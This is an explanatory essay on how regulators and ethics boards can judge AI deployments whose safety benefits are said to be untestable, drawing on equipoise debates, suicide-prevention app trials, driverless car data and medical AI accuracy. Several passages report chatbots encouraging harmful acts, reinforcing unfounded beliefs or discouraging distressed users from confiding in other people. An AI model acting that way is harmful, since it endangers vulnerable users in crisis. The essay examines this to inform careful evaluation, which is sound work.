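# Deciding on risky AI deployments whose claimed safety benefits cannot ethically be tested

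## The problem and the terms needed to judge it

Some AI systems can injure or kill people, including driverless cars, chatbots that people turn to when they feel suicidal, and systems that watch for signs of an attack. Their makers defend them by arguing that they prevent more harm than they cause. Replika, a companion app that its company says has more than 30 million users, is a typical case. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Rödder in an interview in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* that a study had shown the app can reduce suicidal thoughts. Rödder asked how she could rule out a death like those of two young men who had killed themselves after using other chatbots. "We can't guarantee that," she replied. 404 Media reported that the company has cited research on suicidal thoughts to promote the app on social media and in interviews.

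The same pattern occurs in very different fields. A system carries a risk, and someone makes a benefit claim for it, meaning a claim that deploying it will prevent more harm in a named population than a named alternative would. The usual test of such a claim is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to get the system or something else and compare the two groups' outcomes. But a backer or critic says this trial would be unethical or impossible, and a regulator, hospital or ethics board still has to make a decision about deployment.

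Delaying or restricting a deployment often carries risks too. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, puts the number of people who show explicit signs of suicidal intent to ChatGPT at about 1.2 million a week. In *Chatbot Safety* (2026), he writes that what matters is whether chatbots make things better or worse for these people, and he calls the evidence on effectiveness thin. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that heavy-handed rules could shut down disclosure and leave distressed users worse off. In *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), Axios reports that two doctors and 18 other clinicians signed an open letter urging governments to clear a path for driverless cars, which they say already reduce serious injuries.

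### Three ethical objections to a trial

"A trial would be unethical" can mean three quite different things, and they don't support the same decision.

A test can be unethical because the benefit is too certain to withhold. Half the people in the trial would go without the system, and some of them would come to harm it could have prevented. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued this way about driverless cars in a *New York Times* op-ed, which Schneier quotes at length in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Slotkin wrote that when a treatment is working very well, researchers end the study early because "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo".

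This withholding objection is circular. It supports deployment only if somebody already knows that the system prevents harm, and nobody knows because there has been no trial. Slotkin's medical comparison doesn't solve this, because researchers who end a study early already have a control group and decide to stop by comparing the groups. Anyone who uses the objection to justify skipping the trial altogether needs other evidence, comparable to a trial's, that the system prevents harm. Driverless cars at least have a record of crashes and miles to examine, but a chatbot supported only by grateful users has little evidence.

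The speaker may instead mean that the risk is too great to impose on the people who get the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* treats a version of this question, when researchers may expose participants to risk for the benefit of others, as the central problem of its field. In practice, this worry keeps many of the people with most at stake out of research. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews which found that between 60% and 90% of trials of digital treatments for depression and anxiety excluded some people based on suicide risk. A maker can then collect good results from people at low risk and advertise to people at high risk, whom nobody has studied.

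The exposure objection tends to count against general release as well as against a trial. Researchers can enrol a small number of consenting adults, ask them every week about suicidal thoughts, and call anyone whose answers are worrying. General release to millions of people usually has none of these safeguards. If the risk is too great for the trial, it is hard to see how it could be small enough for the release. Jaroszewski and colleagues followed 80 people in a trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder, a condition of distress over imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. One in ten had previously attempted suicide. The weekly questions set off 12 alerts from 11 participants, clinicians followed up, and nobody reported an attempt during the three months. However, the trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts in the previous month, so it provides little evidence about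 people in crisis.

The remaining objection is that testing can put outsiders at risk without their consent, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car. *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Hepner, 2023) argues that this kind of testing turns unsuspecting people into subjects of risky experiments and calls for more robust informed consent. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out that US research rules set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on people outside it and do not require those people's consent. Its example is studies that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease that might then spread to the community. But deployment also exposes bystanders without their consent, and many more of them than a trial would, so the objection applies to both.

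It would be odd for one person to hold both the withholding objection and the exposure objection about the same system and the same people. When informed people disagree about which objection is right, their disagreement closely resembles equipoise, which is uncertainty about which option is better. Many ethicists think equipoise makes it acceptable to assign people to the options by chance.

### When a trial is impractical rather than wrong

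People also call a trial impossible when they mean that it would be too large or too slow, or that the treatment's effects would spill over to the control group. Money, time or a better design can sometimes solve these problems, but a bigger budget does not remove an ethical objection.

When a harm is rare, a test must be very large to measure it. The 2016 RAND paper *Driving to Safety*, whose abstract Schneier reprints, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Fleets at the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. The paper concluded that nobody could do this before releasing the cars. That conclusion rests on the number of miles required and doesn't address whether a comparison would be ethical.

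A trial leaks when the system affects people in both groups. Suppose a city puts driverless taxis in half its districts. The taxis change traffic for human drivers, and they cross into the other districts. Or suppose a few stations install a weapons detection system. Comparing them with the other stations would miss a real benefit if the system deterred attackers across the whole network, and would overstate the benefit if it diverted attackers to stations without the system.

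The systems also change quickly. Developers may update a sepsis-prediction algorithm every week, and a generative model can change daily, so the tested tool may no longer exist in the same form when the trial ends. Handler (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*, gives this as one reason why so few medical AI tools have been tested to see whether they improve health. She also cites the limited appetite and money for long studies.

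### What a trial can find out that other evidence misses

A trial of a suicide-prevention app illustrates the stakes and most of the vocabulary of study design. In *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk*, Bryan, Simon and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 people who were in six American psychiatric units because of a suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts. One group got an app that taught skills from cognitive behaviour therapy in 12 short modules, partly through a chatbot. The other got a control app that looked similar and contained standard material such as safety planning and referrals. Everyone also received the usual treatment.

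The comparator is what people would use if nobody deployed the system, which here is the control app plus usual treatment. The choice of comparator matters because an app can fail to outperform a good one and still be better than nothing. Safety planning is itself a treatment with evidence behind it, and Bryan and colleagues suspect that their control app may have helped people.

Randomisation means that a computer decided who got which app, rather than a doctor or a patient. The aim is to prevent confounding, which is a difference between the groups, other than the system itself, that affects the outcome. When James Lind tested scurvy remedies on twelve sailors in 1747, he picked men who were as alike as he could find. But he also chose who got the oranges and lemons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his choices could have influenced the result. Random assignment removes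 that influence, but it can still produce uneven groups by luck. This happened to some extent in the app trial, where more of the app group had borderline personality disorder, and the researchers adjusted for it.

Before the trial, someone could reasonably have objected to withholding the app from the control group. In earlier trials, therapists delivering the same kind of therapy in person had cut suicide attempts by 40% to 60%. The researchers planned on the assumption that about 5% of the app group would attempt suicide within a year, against 13% of the control group. The trial's estimates were 18% for the app group and 9% for the control group. Among the patients who were followed up, 20 of 127 in the app group attempted suicide at least once, against 11 of 139 in the control group. That gap could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a fourfold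 higher rate of first attempts with the app. But the data showed no sign of the expected benefit, and the trial's monitoring board recommended that enrolment stop early.

The results for suicidal thoughts were better. These thoughts fell in both groups, and they kept falling in the app group after they had begun to rise again in the control group, although the difference in total improvement at week 24 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suicidal thoughts are a surrogate outcome here, something easier to measure that stands in for the harm one cares about. A study that measured only thoughts might have reported that the app was promising. Kuyda's claim for Replika is also about suicidal thoughts, so concluding that Replika saves lives requires the further assumption that reducing these thoughts prevents deaths.

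The trial also contains an observational study, which compares outcomes without controlling who gets the system or, in this case, how much of it they use. Among patients with earlier suicide attempts, each additional module completed was associated with a 14% lower rate of attempts. This doesn't show that completing more modules prevented attempts, because patients decided for themselves how far to go. Those who finished more may have been less ill or better supported, or may not have had a crisis that interrupted them. The control app showed no such association, which is weak evidence against the idea that keen users always do better. It is only weak evidence because the therapy app made users finish practice exercises before they could move on, and so may have selected for different people. An unplanned analysis also found 58% fewer repeat attempts with the app in this subgroup, a result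 that a further trial could test but that a seller should not advertise.

So researchers can randomise people at high risk of suicide if those people consent and a research ethics board approves. This board, called an institutional review board in the United States, is the committee that must approve research on people. In another trial, reported in *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, Torok, McGillivray and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of an app with a sham app in people aged 17 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Neither trial tested a general-purpose chatbot, whose answers are much harder to predict than the content of a fixed course of modules.

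### What a benefit claim has to state

A regulator can judge a safety claim only if it states the population, the comparator, the outcome, the net effect after harms, and the version of the system. The claim "our chatbot saves lives", for example, is so vague that no evidence could show it to be false.

The population comes first because averages can hide the people who matter most. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. People with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits. But 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts said a chatbot had at some point encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those without active suicidal thoughts.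 Of the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital within the year, 19 reported at least one of these harms.

For most people in this survey, no help at all is the wrong comparator, though makers of chatbots like to use it. Of the respondents, 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden or worry another person, so some of them might otherwise have talked to a friend. Human care is also an imperfect standard. Insel cites a report that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder.

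The outcome should be the harm itself, or a surrogate with good evidence that it tracks the harm, measured over a stated period. Predictive accuracy is not an adequate outcome, because a system may predict very well who is in danger without its use making anyone safer. Whether it makes people safer depends on what people and institutions do with the prediction. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) draw this distinction between accuracy and benefit for AI regulation generally in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

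Net effect means harms prevented minus harms caused. About 75% of the survey's respondents said AI was often or very often helpful, and 3% said it was often or very often harmful. Subtracting the second figure from the first does not give the net effect, because many soothing conversations do not make up for a death, and people who had died could not answer the survey. Users' ratings can also miss some harms. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT before her death. It recommended a crisis line, but her mother believes it also kept her from opening up to other people, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Only a comparison with similar people who lacked the chatbot could show how often it keeps people from opening up to others and how often it leads them to do so.

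The version matters because evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. 404 Media reported that when Replika's company announced good news about research on Reddit, one user replied that the app might have been helpful in 2021, before it changed.

With all five parts in place, "our chatbot saves lives" might become this invented example:

> Adults leaving psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt will make at least a fifth fewer suicide attempts over twelve months if, in addition to usual care, they are offered version 4.2 of the chatbot, with its crisis alerts switched on, instead of a safety-planning app. The count includes every attempt in both groups, whatever its cause. Deaths and readmissions will not increase.

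Counting every attempt automatically subtracts much of the harm from the benefit, since attempts the chatbot provoked offset those it prevented. The claim may well be false, but people can now argue about whether it is, and a maker with evidence only for mildly anxious students using version 3 can see how far that evidence falls short. Mukundan and colleagues would count a benefit in a decision only to the extent that evidence supports the inference behind it, which seems the right rule for a claim like this one.

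A regulator, ethics board or deployer facing such a claim can make one of four decisions. It can refuse, which leaves people with the comparator. It can give research-only permission, which limits use to a study designed to settle the benefit claim. It can give conditional permission, allowing general use while the developer gathers required evidence but keeping the power to withdraw permission. Or it can give full permission.

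## Whether a controlled trial would be unethical

A regulator can grant research-only permission only if the study would be ethical, so it has to check any claim that the study would be unethical. The usual test is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which option is better, which *Evidence-based uncertainty* treats as a requirement for any randomised trial. But ethicists disagree about whose uncertainty counts and how much is needed, so one version of the rule can permit a trial that another forbids.

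### Uncertainty in one doctor's mind

The law professor Charles Fried introduced the term "equipoise" in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. As London explains in *Equipoise* (2020), Fried thought that a doctor owes complete loyalty to each patient's health, but in a trial the treatment is assigned at random. He argued that a doctor could accept random assignment and remain loyal to the patient only when personally undecided about which treatment would be better for that patient.

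For Fried, a doctor is in equipoise only when *p* × *b* is the same for both treatments, where *p* is the chance that a treatment works and *b* is its benefit after subtracting harms. If two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping, but drug A helps more when it works, the doctor must prescribe A and may not enrol the patient in a trial.

Almost any information upsets this balance. A doctor who has read one promising report is out of equipoise before the trial begins, and one who starts out undecided will soon lean one way as results come in. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that each pair of patients in a trial adds as much evidence as any other pair. So on Fried's view, a doctor who feels uneasy about randomising the last few patients, when the result is nearly conclusive, should have felt uneasy after the first few. Hiding the results from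 the doctors doesn't help. Freedman compared a doctor who agrees not to look at them to one who never calls the laboratory for a patient's test results.

London also argues that Fried's rule blocks the trials that would teach doctors something new. The rule does allow a trial when doctors have good evidence that two treatments are equally good. If that evidence is correct, the trial can run to the end without giving any doctor a reason to prefer one treatment, but it will only confirm what the doctors already knew.

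If someone concludes that a trial would be wrong because they are personally convinced that an AI system saves lives, they are applying something like Fried's rule.

### Disagreement among experts

Freedman replaced Fried's rule with clinical equipoise, which requires uncertainty within the expert community. When the trial starts, informed experts must disagree about which option is better, or be about to disagree because a new option has some promising evidence. The trial must also have a design that could reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement if it succeeds.

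Individual experts can be quite certain under this rule, as long as they disagree with one another. Freedman imagined investigators telling an ethics committee that they would want the new treatment for their own families, and he thought the trial was still ethical. He reasoned that good medical practice depends on what the profession can establish together, so a doctor's private preference carries no ethical weight until public evidence for it would convince colleagues. But if the preference is strong and rests on more than a hunch, the doctor may have to tell patients about it before they enrol.

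*Two Dogmas of Research Ethics and the Integrative Approach to Human-Subjects Research* (London 2007) describes a case that makes this easier to accept. A patient sees two doctors, each of whom is sure of one treatment and warns against the other. The patient learns at the library that the doctors belong to rival schools of thought and that nothing shows which school is right. Fried's rule would keep this patient out of a trial because neither doctor is uncertain. The patient would then have to choose a doctor, and therefore a treatment, more or less at random, and nobody would learn anything from the outcome. London calls excluding the patient from a trial in this way unjustified paternalism.

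The design condition also matters because a trial can be too tightly controlled for its results to apply to ordinary practice, as Freedman warned. A chatbot trial that enrolled only mildly anxious students and had a clinician watching every conversation might be very safe, but it would not change any expert's mind about releasing the chatbot to people in crisis. By Freedman's standard, the trial would be unethical if researchers presented it as a test of that release.

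Researchers can also use clinical equipoise to decide when to stop testing a treatment. *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) describes a review of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The estimate of its effect had settled after 12 trials. The reviewers argued that attention to equipoise could have prevented the other 52, which gave thousands of patients inferior care for little scientific gain.

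It is hard to decide how much disagreement is enough. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, suggest imagining a chart of how confident each informed expert is, from 0 to 100%, that the new option is better than the old one. Equipoise requires a "reasonable minority" on each side of 50%, not an even split. They think the best time for a trial is when most experts still favour the old option and a minority has begun to prefer the new one.

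Waiting can make a trial harder to run and its results less persuasive. In 1970 a well-run trial indicated that tolbutamide, a widely used diabetes drug, was ineffective and possibly harmful, and many doctors refused to believe it. London and colleagues suspect that an earlier trial, before the drug had so many committed supporters, might have avoided the long controversy. The same could easily happen with an AI system that spreads to millions of users before anyone tests it.

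London and colleagues do not say how large a reasonable minority has to be, or whether a few very confident experts should outweigh many mildly doubtful ones, so an ethics board has to use its own judgement on both questions.

### Extending the rule beyond doctors

Freedman, like Fried, based his rule on what doctors owe their patients. This makes it hard to apply to most AI systems, since the engineers who run a driverless taxi fleet, for example, have no patients. London sets out four questions that any equipoise rule has to answer, and his own answers don't rely on a doctor's duties.

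| Question | Fried | Freedman | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the rule bind researchers? | A doctor owes loyalty to each patient | Doctors owe patients competent care | Participants are the moral equals of the people the research will benefit |
| Whose uncertainty counts? | The individual doctor's | The expert medical community's | That of experts in the relevant field |
| What does uncertainty consist of? | Equal expected benefit | Honest disagreement among informed clinicians | Experts disagree, or cannot say, which option is best for this person |
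| When does it end? | When the doctor leans one way | When no open-minded, informed clinician would still choose the losing option | When evidence has largely resolved the experts' conflict or uncertainty |

London defends the wider rule by pointing out that economists, psychologists and public health researchers also run randomised trials that expose people to risk. If the rule came from a doctor's duty, the same study would face a different ethical standard depending on whether a doctor or an economist ran it, when the standard ought to depend on the danger to participants.

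He then distinguishes basic interests from personal interests. Basic interests are the health, abilities and freedom that anyone needs to make and follow a plan for their life. Personal interests are whatever an individual values, such as comfort or free time. Researchers may ask volunteers to sacrifice some of their personal interests. But when illness, injury or a similar hazard threatens someone's basic interests, every option in the trial must be one that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that person.

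Research can also add risks that bring the participant no benefit. London would cap these risks at the level society already accepts in comparable public service, such as paramedic work and volunteer firefighting.

For a driverless car trial, the relevant experts would include people who study road injuries. If some would advise a city to admit the cars now and others would advise waiting, a trial that randomly assigned districts to do one or the other could satisfy this part of London's rule. The risk to bystanders, who have not consented, would need a separate justification.

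### Whether research owes people what medicine owes them

Some ethicists reject the idea of equipoise. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued that treating people and studying them are different activities with different ethics. They developed the argument in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007).

Researchers take blood, perform lumbar punctures and run scans purely to collect data. No expert thinks these procedures help the participant, so a doctor could not justify them as care. Yet almost everyone accepts them in research when the risks are small and participants consent. Miller and Brody ask why temporarily withholding a treatment should be different if the risk is no greater.

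They also argue that equipoise conflates the idea that a trial should address a question whose answer nobody knows with the separate idea that no participant should get a treatment experts know to be inferior. Suppose researchers compare a new antidepressant with a placebo. Nobody knows whether the new drug works, so the trial meets the first requirement. But other antidepressants do work, so the placebo group gets inferior treatment and the trial violates clinical equipoise.

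Suppose that other researchers want to scan the brains of people with untreated depression for six weeks, without testing any treatment. The participants would run the same risk of getting worse as those in a six-week placebo trial. Under the most developed version of equipoise, a review board might still approve the scanning study and reject the trial. Miller and Brody find that incoherent, and the difference is hard to justify.

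They would judge both studies by the same requirements. The question must be valuable and the design sound. Researchers must reduce the risks and keep them below an acceptable limit, choose participants fairly, get their consent and submit to independent review. Annette Rid and Franklin Miller, writing in the same debate as Hey and colleagues, defend a similar approach with an absolute upper limit on risk.

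Paul Miller and Charles Weijer defend the distinction between the two depression studies. Under their system, which London describes and which is called component analysis, a procedure that might benefit the participant must satisfy clinical equipoise, while a procedure done only for research must have risks that are reasonable given the knowledge it will produce. Miller and Weijer justify the stricter standard for treatments by saying that sick people keep their claim to care when they join a study.

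Miller and Weijer also want a check when each patient enrols. Under this check, a doctor may offer the trial unless they believe it would be medically irresponsible to do so and have evidence that ought to convince colleagues. London objects that this brings back Fried's problem. If two camps of experts each thought the other's treatment irresponsible, no doctor could enrol anyone, and patients would go on getting whatever their own doctor favoured.

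London replies to Miller and Brody by dropping the doctor's special duty but keeping the protection for participants. His rule covers basic interests, so it can allow a placebo for baldness or mild allergies even though treatments exist. It also applies one framework to every procedure. He objects that Miller and Brody let researchers trade participants' welfare for knowledge without saying how to measure the knowledge or how much risk it can justify. Miller and Brody answer that this is a matter of judgement. London has a point, but deciding what counts as a "reasonable minority" under his own rule also takes judgement.

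For AI, the two sides will often agree. In a trial of a chatbot for major depression, for example, everyone might get usual care and half might also get the chatbot. Both sides can approve this trial if experts disagree about whether the chatbot adds anything and the other safeguards are in place. The two sides may disagree if the trial instead keeps everyone off established treatments for six weeks and compares the chatbot with a sham app. That trial would violate equipoise, but Miller and Brody could allow it for people at low risk who consent and whom the researchers monitor closely.

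Freedman's rule and Rid and Franklin Miller's approach can also differ on when to stop a trial. Under Freedman's rule, the trial ends once the evidence would persuade every open-minded expert. Rid and Miller would sometimes continue the trial to get a definitive answer, if the risk to the group doing worse stayed acceptable.

In these examples, the critics of equipoise permit more research than its defenders do, so a company that wants to avoid a trial gains little by rejecting equipoise. Even if its system were clearly better than the comparator, Miller and Brody might let researchers withhold it for a short time when little was at stake. If withholding it could lead to deaths, their limit on risk would probably rule that out too. The dispute continues, and *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) discusses when equipoise should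 matter in newer kinds of cancer trial.

### When the developer holds most of the data

Clinical equipoise depends on expert opinion, and with AI it is often unclear who the experts are. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article in the medical journal JAMA arguing that AI already outperforms doctors at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease. The JAMA authors included the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, a health technology chief executive and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. Practising doctors sharply disagreed.

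Each side could try to win by declaring the other unqualified, since the investors may have a financial interest in the answer and the doctors may be defending their jobs. But a benefit claim is about what happens to people, so the experts should be those who understand the outcome and the comparator. For a suicide-prevention chatbot, that includes suicide researchers and clinicians who treat people in crisis. Engineers should also take part because they know how the system fails, but they can't tell from how a model works whether its users make fewer suicide attempts.

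The experts must also be informed, which is hard when only the developer has the conversation logs, crash records or test results. Under Freedman's rule, evidence has to be public before it can settle a disagreement, so the developer could not dismiss outside experts' opinions on the grounds that only its own staff are informed.

The opposite mistake is to treat outsiders' ignorance as equipoise. If the developer's private data show that the system is dangerous, an ethics board could approve a trial that exposes people to a harm the developer already knows about. Freedman's point about the doctor who never calls the laboratory also applies here. Before deciding whether experts disagree, a board should ask for the data and have independent experts examine them, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, an expert panel agreed that trials of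 autonomous AI should document the data behind the system's training and validation. If a developer refuses to share the data, the board should give no weight to the hidden evidence of benefit and should worry about what else the data contain.

### Whether a developer's confidence is enough

A developer's confidence alone does not end clinical equipoise. Like Freedman's investigators, who would choose the new treatment for their own families, the developer can still run the trial, but it should tell participants what it believes and that other experts disagree.

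Developers usually have accuracy figures, but these often don't settle whether an AI would help patients. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) explains why. Many studies test an AI on old images and compare it with a handful of doctors who cannot talk to the patient or read the medical record. They measure correct diagnoses, but finding more small growths may prevent cancer or may only lead to unnecessary surgery. They also test the AI against doctors, although in practice doctors would probably use it for advice.

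One example concerns childhood cataracts. A study published in 2017 reported that an AI had an advantage over doctors. In a randomised trial published in 2019, the AI was less accurate than senior consultants. Today's systems are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to their accuracy. But it shows that an advantage on stored data can disappear in a clinic.

Embryo selection shows how a high accuracy figure can mislead. In vitro fertilisation usually produces several embryos, and an embryologist chooses one to transfer to the womb. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed AI systems that make this choice. One of them, IVY, predicted which embryos would lead to a pregnancy with a detectable heartbeat. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

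The AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. But most of the embryos in IVY's data were so poor that an embryologist would have discarded them. Suppose a system scores every hopeless embryo below all the others and scores the rest at random. If 80% of the failures are hopeless, its AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system would be useless for choosing between two healthy-looking embryos, which is the choice clinics need help with, even though many people would call its AUC outstanding.

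Another system was 97% accurate at separating good embryos from poor ones, but its developers had left out the fair ones. Its accuracy was also measured against embryologists' assessments of the embryos, so the result is not direct evidence about births.

Afnan and colleagues found it very hard to say whether equipoise existed. The answer depended on whether clinics would use the AI for every case or only for difficult ones, whether staff would always follow it, and which patients the published figures represented. At the time, they found no published randomised trial and no validation study from a different clinic. They concluded that clinics should not adopt the systems before careful trials.

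Their uncertainty about equipoise need not rule out a trial. London and colleagues suggest that when experts know too little to form a view, cheaper and safer studies should come first. Here that would mean testing the AI on embryo records from other clinics, counting only embryos that staff would consider transferring, and deciding exactly how clinics would use it. If some experts then favoured the AI and others did not, a trial would be ethical. The missing evidence would not justify skipping these steps and putting the AI into general use.

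Researchers do run controlled trials of AI in medicine. Genin and Grote, relying on a 2020 commentary, counted seven completed trials. *AI in Medicine* (2025) cites a review that found 86, though more than two-thirds were too small or had questionable methods. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* draws on the experience of investigators who used funding from the US National Institutes of Health to run a randomised trial of an autonomous AI that screens for diabetic eye disease. Anyone who says that randomised trials of medical AI are unethical in principle has to explain why all of these were unethical.

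A developer's evidence can still end equipoise if outsiders examine it and it convinces the sceptics. Freedman accepted that the first evidence for a new treatment is occasionally strong enough to do this without a trial.

### When experts agree only about the average

A system can help people on average but harm some of them. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them at high risk of suicide. Without the chatbot, 9 of the 900 low-risk users and 10 of the high-risk users would attempt suicide in a year, a total of 19. With it, 3 low-risk users and 13 high-risk users would, a total of 16. The chatbot reduces the total by three but causes three more attempts among the people in most danger.

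In reality, nobody would know the figures for the high-risk group so precisely. Experts might agree that the chatbot helps on average and still disagree about that group, especially because trials so often exclude people at risk of suicide. Freedman recognised that equipoise can end for one identifiable group before others. London goes further and applies his test to each participant. He uses the same approach to defend trials that adjust participants' odds of being assigned to each treatment as results arrive.

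Equipoise may therefore be over for the 900 low-risk users but not for the 100 high-risk users. It would be wrong to withhold the chatbot from low-risk users for a trial, but a trial in the high-risk group could be ethical, with close monitoring and a comparator that experts consider adequate care. The developer cannot use the good average to argue that this trial is unnecessary. If experts came to agree that the chatbot harmed high-risk users, equipoise would be over for that group too, and the developer should keep the chatbot away from them.

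Sometimes the relevant group is the professionals who use the system. Genin and Grote describe a study of dermatologists who used an AI to help diagnose skin cancer. Less experienced doctors improved significantly, while experienced ones improved only slightly. Experienced doctors who were already confident rarely changed their minds to agree with the AI, but when they did, they tended to be wrong. A hospital staffed by senior specialists could reasonably want its own trial even if the average result was good.

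### How to test the sentence "a trial would be unethical"

Someone who hears this sentence can work through six questions.

1. **What would each group get?** The speaker may be objecting to one comparator, such as leaving suicidal people with no help. Giving everyone usual care and adding the system for half of them may answer the objection.
2. **Would a reasonable minority of informed experts choose each option for these people?** If so, the speaker's own certainty does not make the trial unethical.
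3. **What evidence made the speaker certain?** If only the developer has seen it, independent experts need to examine it before it can count as a reason to skip the trial.
4. **Is the answer the same for everyone?** If it differs for an identifiable group, that group needs its own decision.
5. **Could the result change the experts' minds?** If not, the researchers should redesign the trial or drop it.
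6. **Are the remaining risks acceptable, and can participants consent to them?** Both sides of the equipoise debate require this, and a trial can fail here even when experts disagree about the benefit.

If no informed expert would still choose the comparator, a controlled trial would be unethical, and the evidence that persuaded the experts may justify permitting the deployment without one. If no informed expert would choose the AI system, a trial would also be unethical, and the regulator should refuse the deployment.

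## When a benefit is said to be too obvious to test

People who want to skip a trial often claim that theirs is one of the rare cases where early evidence alone ends equipoise, and many compare their treatment to a parachute.

### The parachute argument

The comparison comes from a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003), in which Smith and Pell searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They then raised the usual doubts about observational evidence. Some people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without a parachute, and parachutes injure some of the people who use them. People who jump without one probably have more psychiatric illness, and may differ in income and smoking, so perhaps parachute users are just healthier. Smith and Pell concluded that either doctors could use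 common sense in exceptional circumstances, or the strictest believers in trials could volunteer for a parachute trial.

The joke works because everyone knows that people who fall out of aeroplanes without a parachute almost always die, and from a single cause. With a parachute, about one jump in 100,000 is fatal. The effect appears within minutes, and differences in income or smoking between the two groups could not explain it.

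Most of the harms that AI systems might prevent are much less predictable. In the app trial by Bryan and colleagues, roughly nine in ten people in the control group did not attempt suicide during the year. A user who credits a chatbot with keeping them alive can't tell whether they would have been in that majority without it. Similarly, a station that nobody plans to attack will have no attacks whether or not its weapons detector works.

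In 2018 another team ran a randomised trial of parachutes. It found no significant benefit, because the only people willing to take part jumped from small aircraft parked on the ground. The team warned that when people already believe in a treatment, a trial may enrol mainly those who need it least, and ENTtoday (2019) took that warning seriously. A disappointing result from a chatbot trial that excluded suicidal people would have the same weakness.

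### How often the comparison holds

*A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (Powell, Olivier and Prasad, 2022) describes an analysis of 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell. In 35 of them, the writers argued that a particular medical practice was like a parachute. The analysts looked for randomised trials of those 35 practices and found them for 22.

| Result of the trials | Practices |
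|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 6 |
| No benefit, or net harm | 5 |
| Mixed results | 5 |
| Trial halted | 2 |
| Trial still under way | 4 |

Researchers had managed to start trials of nearly two-thirds of the practices, and only 6 of the 16 with results showed a clear benefit. The five successful practices whose effect the analysts could calculate each spared between 11 and 31 of every 100 patients a bad outcome, whereas a parachute spares more than 99 of every 100 jumpers. Those are very good treatments, but a doctor who only watched patients could easily miss an effect of that size or imagine one that wasn't there.

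Because the sample includes only people who chose to use the analogy in print, a regulator can't use the analysis to estimate how often obvious-looking benefits are real. Hardly anyone writes an article to defend pressing on a bleeding wound, so the most obvious benefits are probably missing. Some of the 13 practices without a trial, such as emergency surgery for bleeding between the skull and the brain, may also deserve the comparison.

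It does suggest that a researcher's use of the word "parachute" is poor evidence that a practice works. If mixed results count as successes, half of the 22 practices succeeded, which is about the usual rate for treatments tested in trials. Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, cites an older review in which 49% of new treatments in surgery and anaesthesia beat the standard ones, although their inventors had usually been sure they would.

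### How large an effect has to be

Doctors accept many treatments without asking for a trial, including insulin for diabetes and stitches for large wounds, even though their benefits are less obvious than a parachute's. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, looked for what these treatments have in common and proposed a rule of thumb based on the rate ratio, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in the other. Even without randomisation, an effect is probably real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of getting such a difference by chance is below 0.01. They were most confident when the effect came soon after treatment and the condition had previously been stable.

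Glasziou and colleagues give the example of a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blocks the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, then it had stayed in place for 720 ten-second periods. They count half a success across those 720 periods to avoid dividing by zero, so the rate ratio is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440. Because people tend to report their successes, Glasziou and colleagues looked for a series of cases rather than relying on one child, and found one in which the technique had worked for 15 of 19 children.

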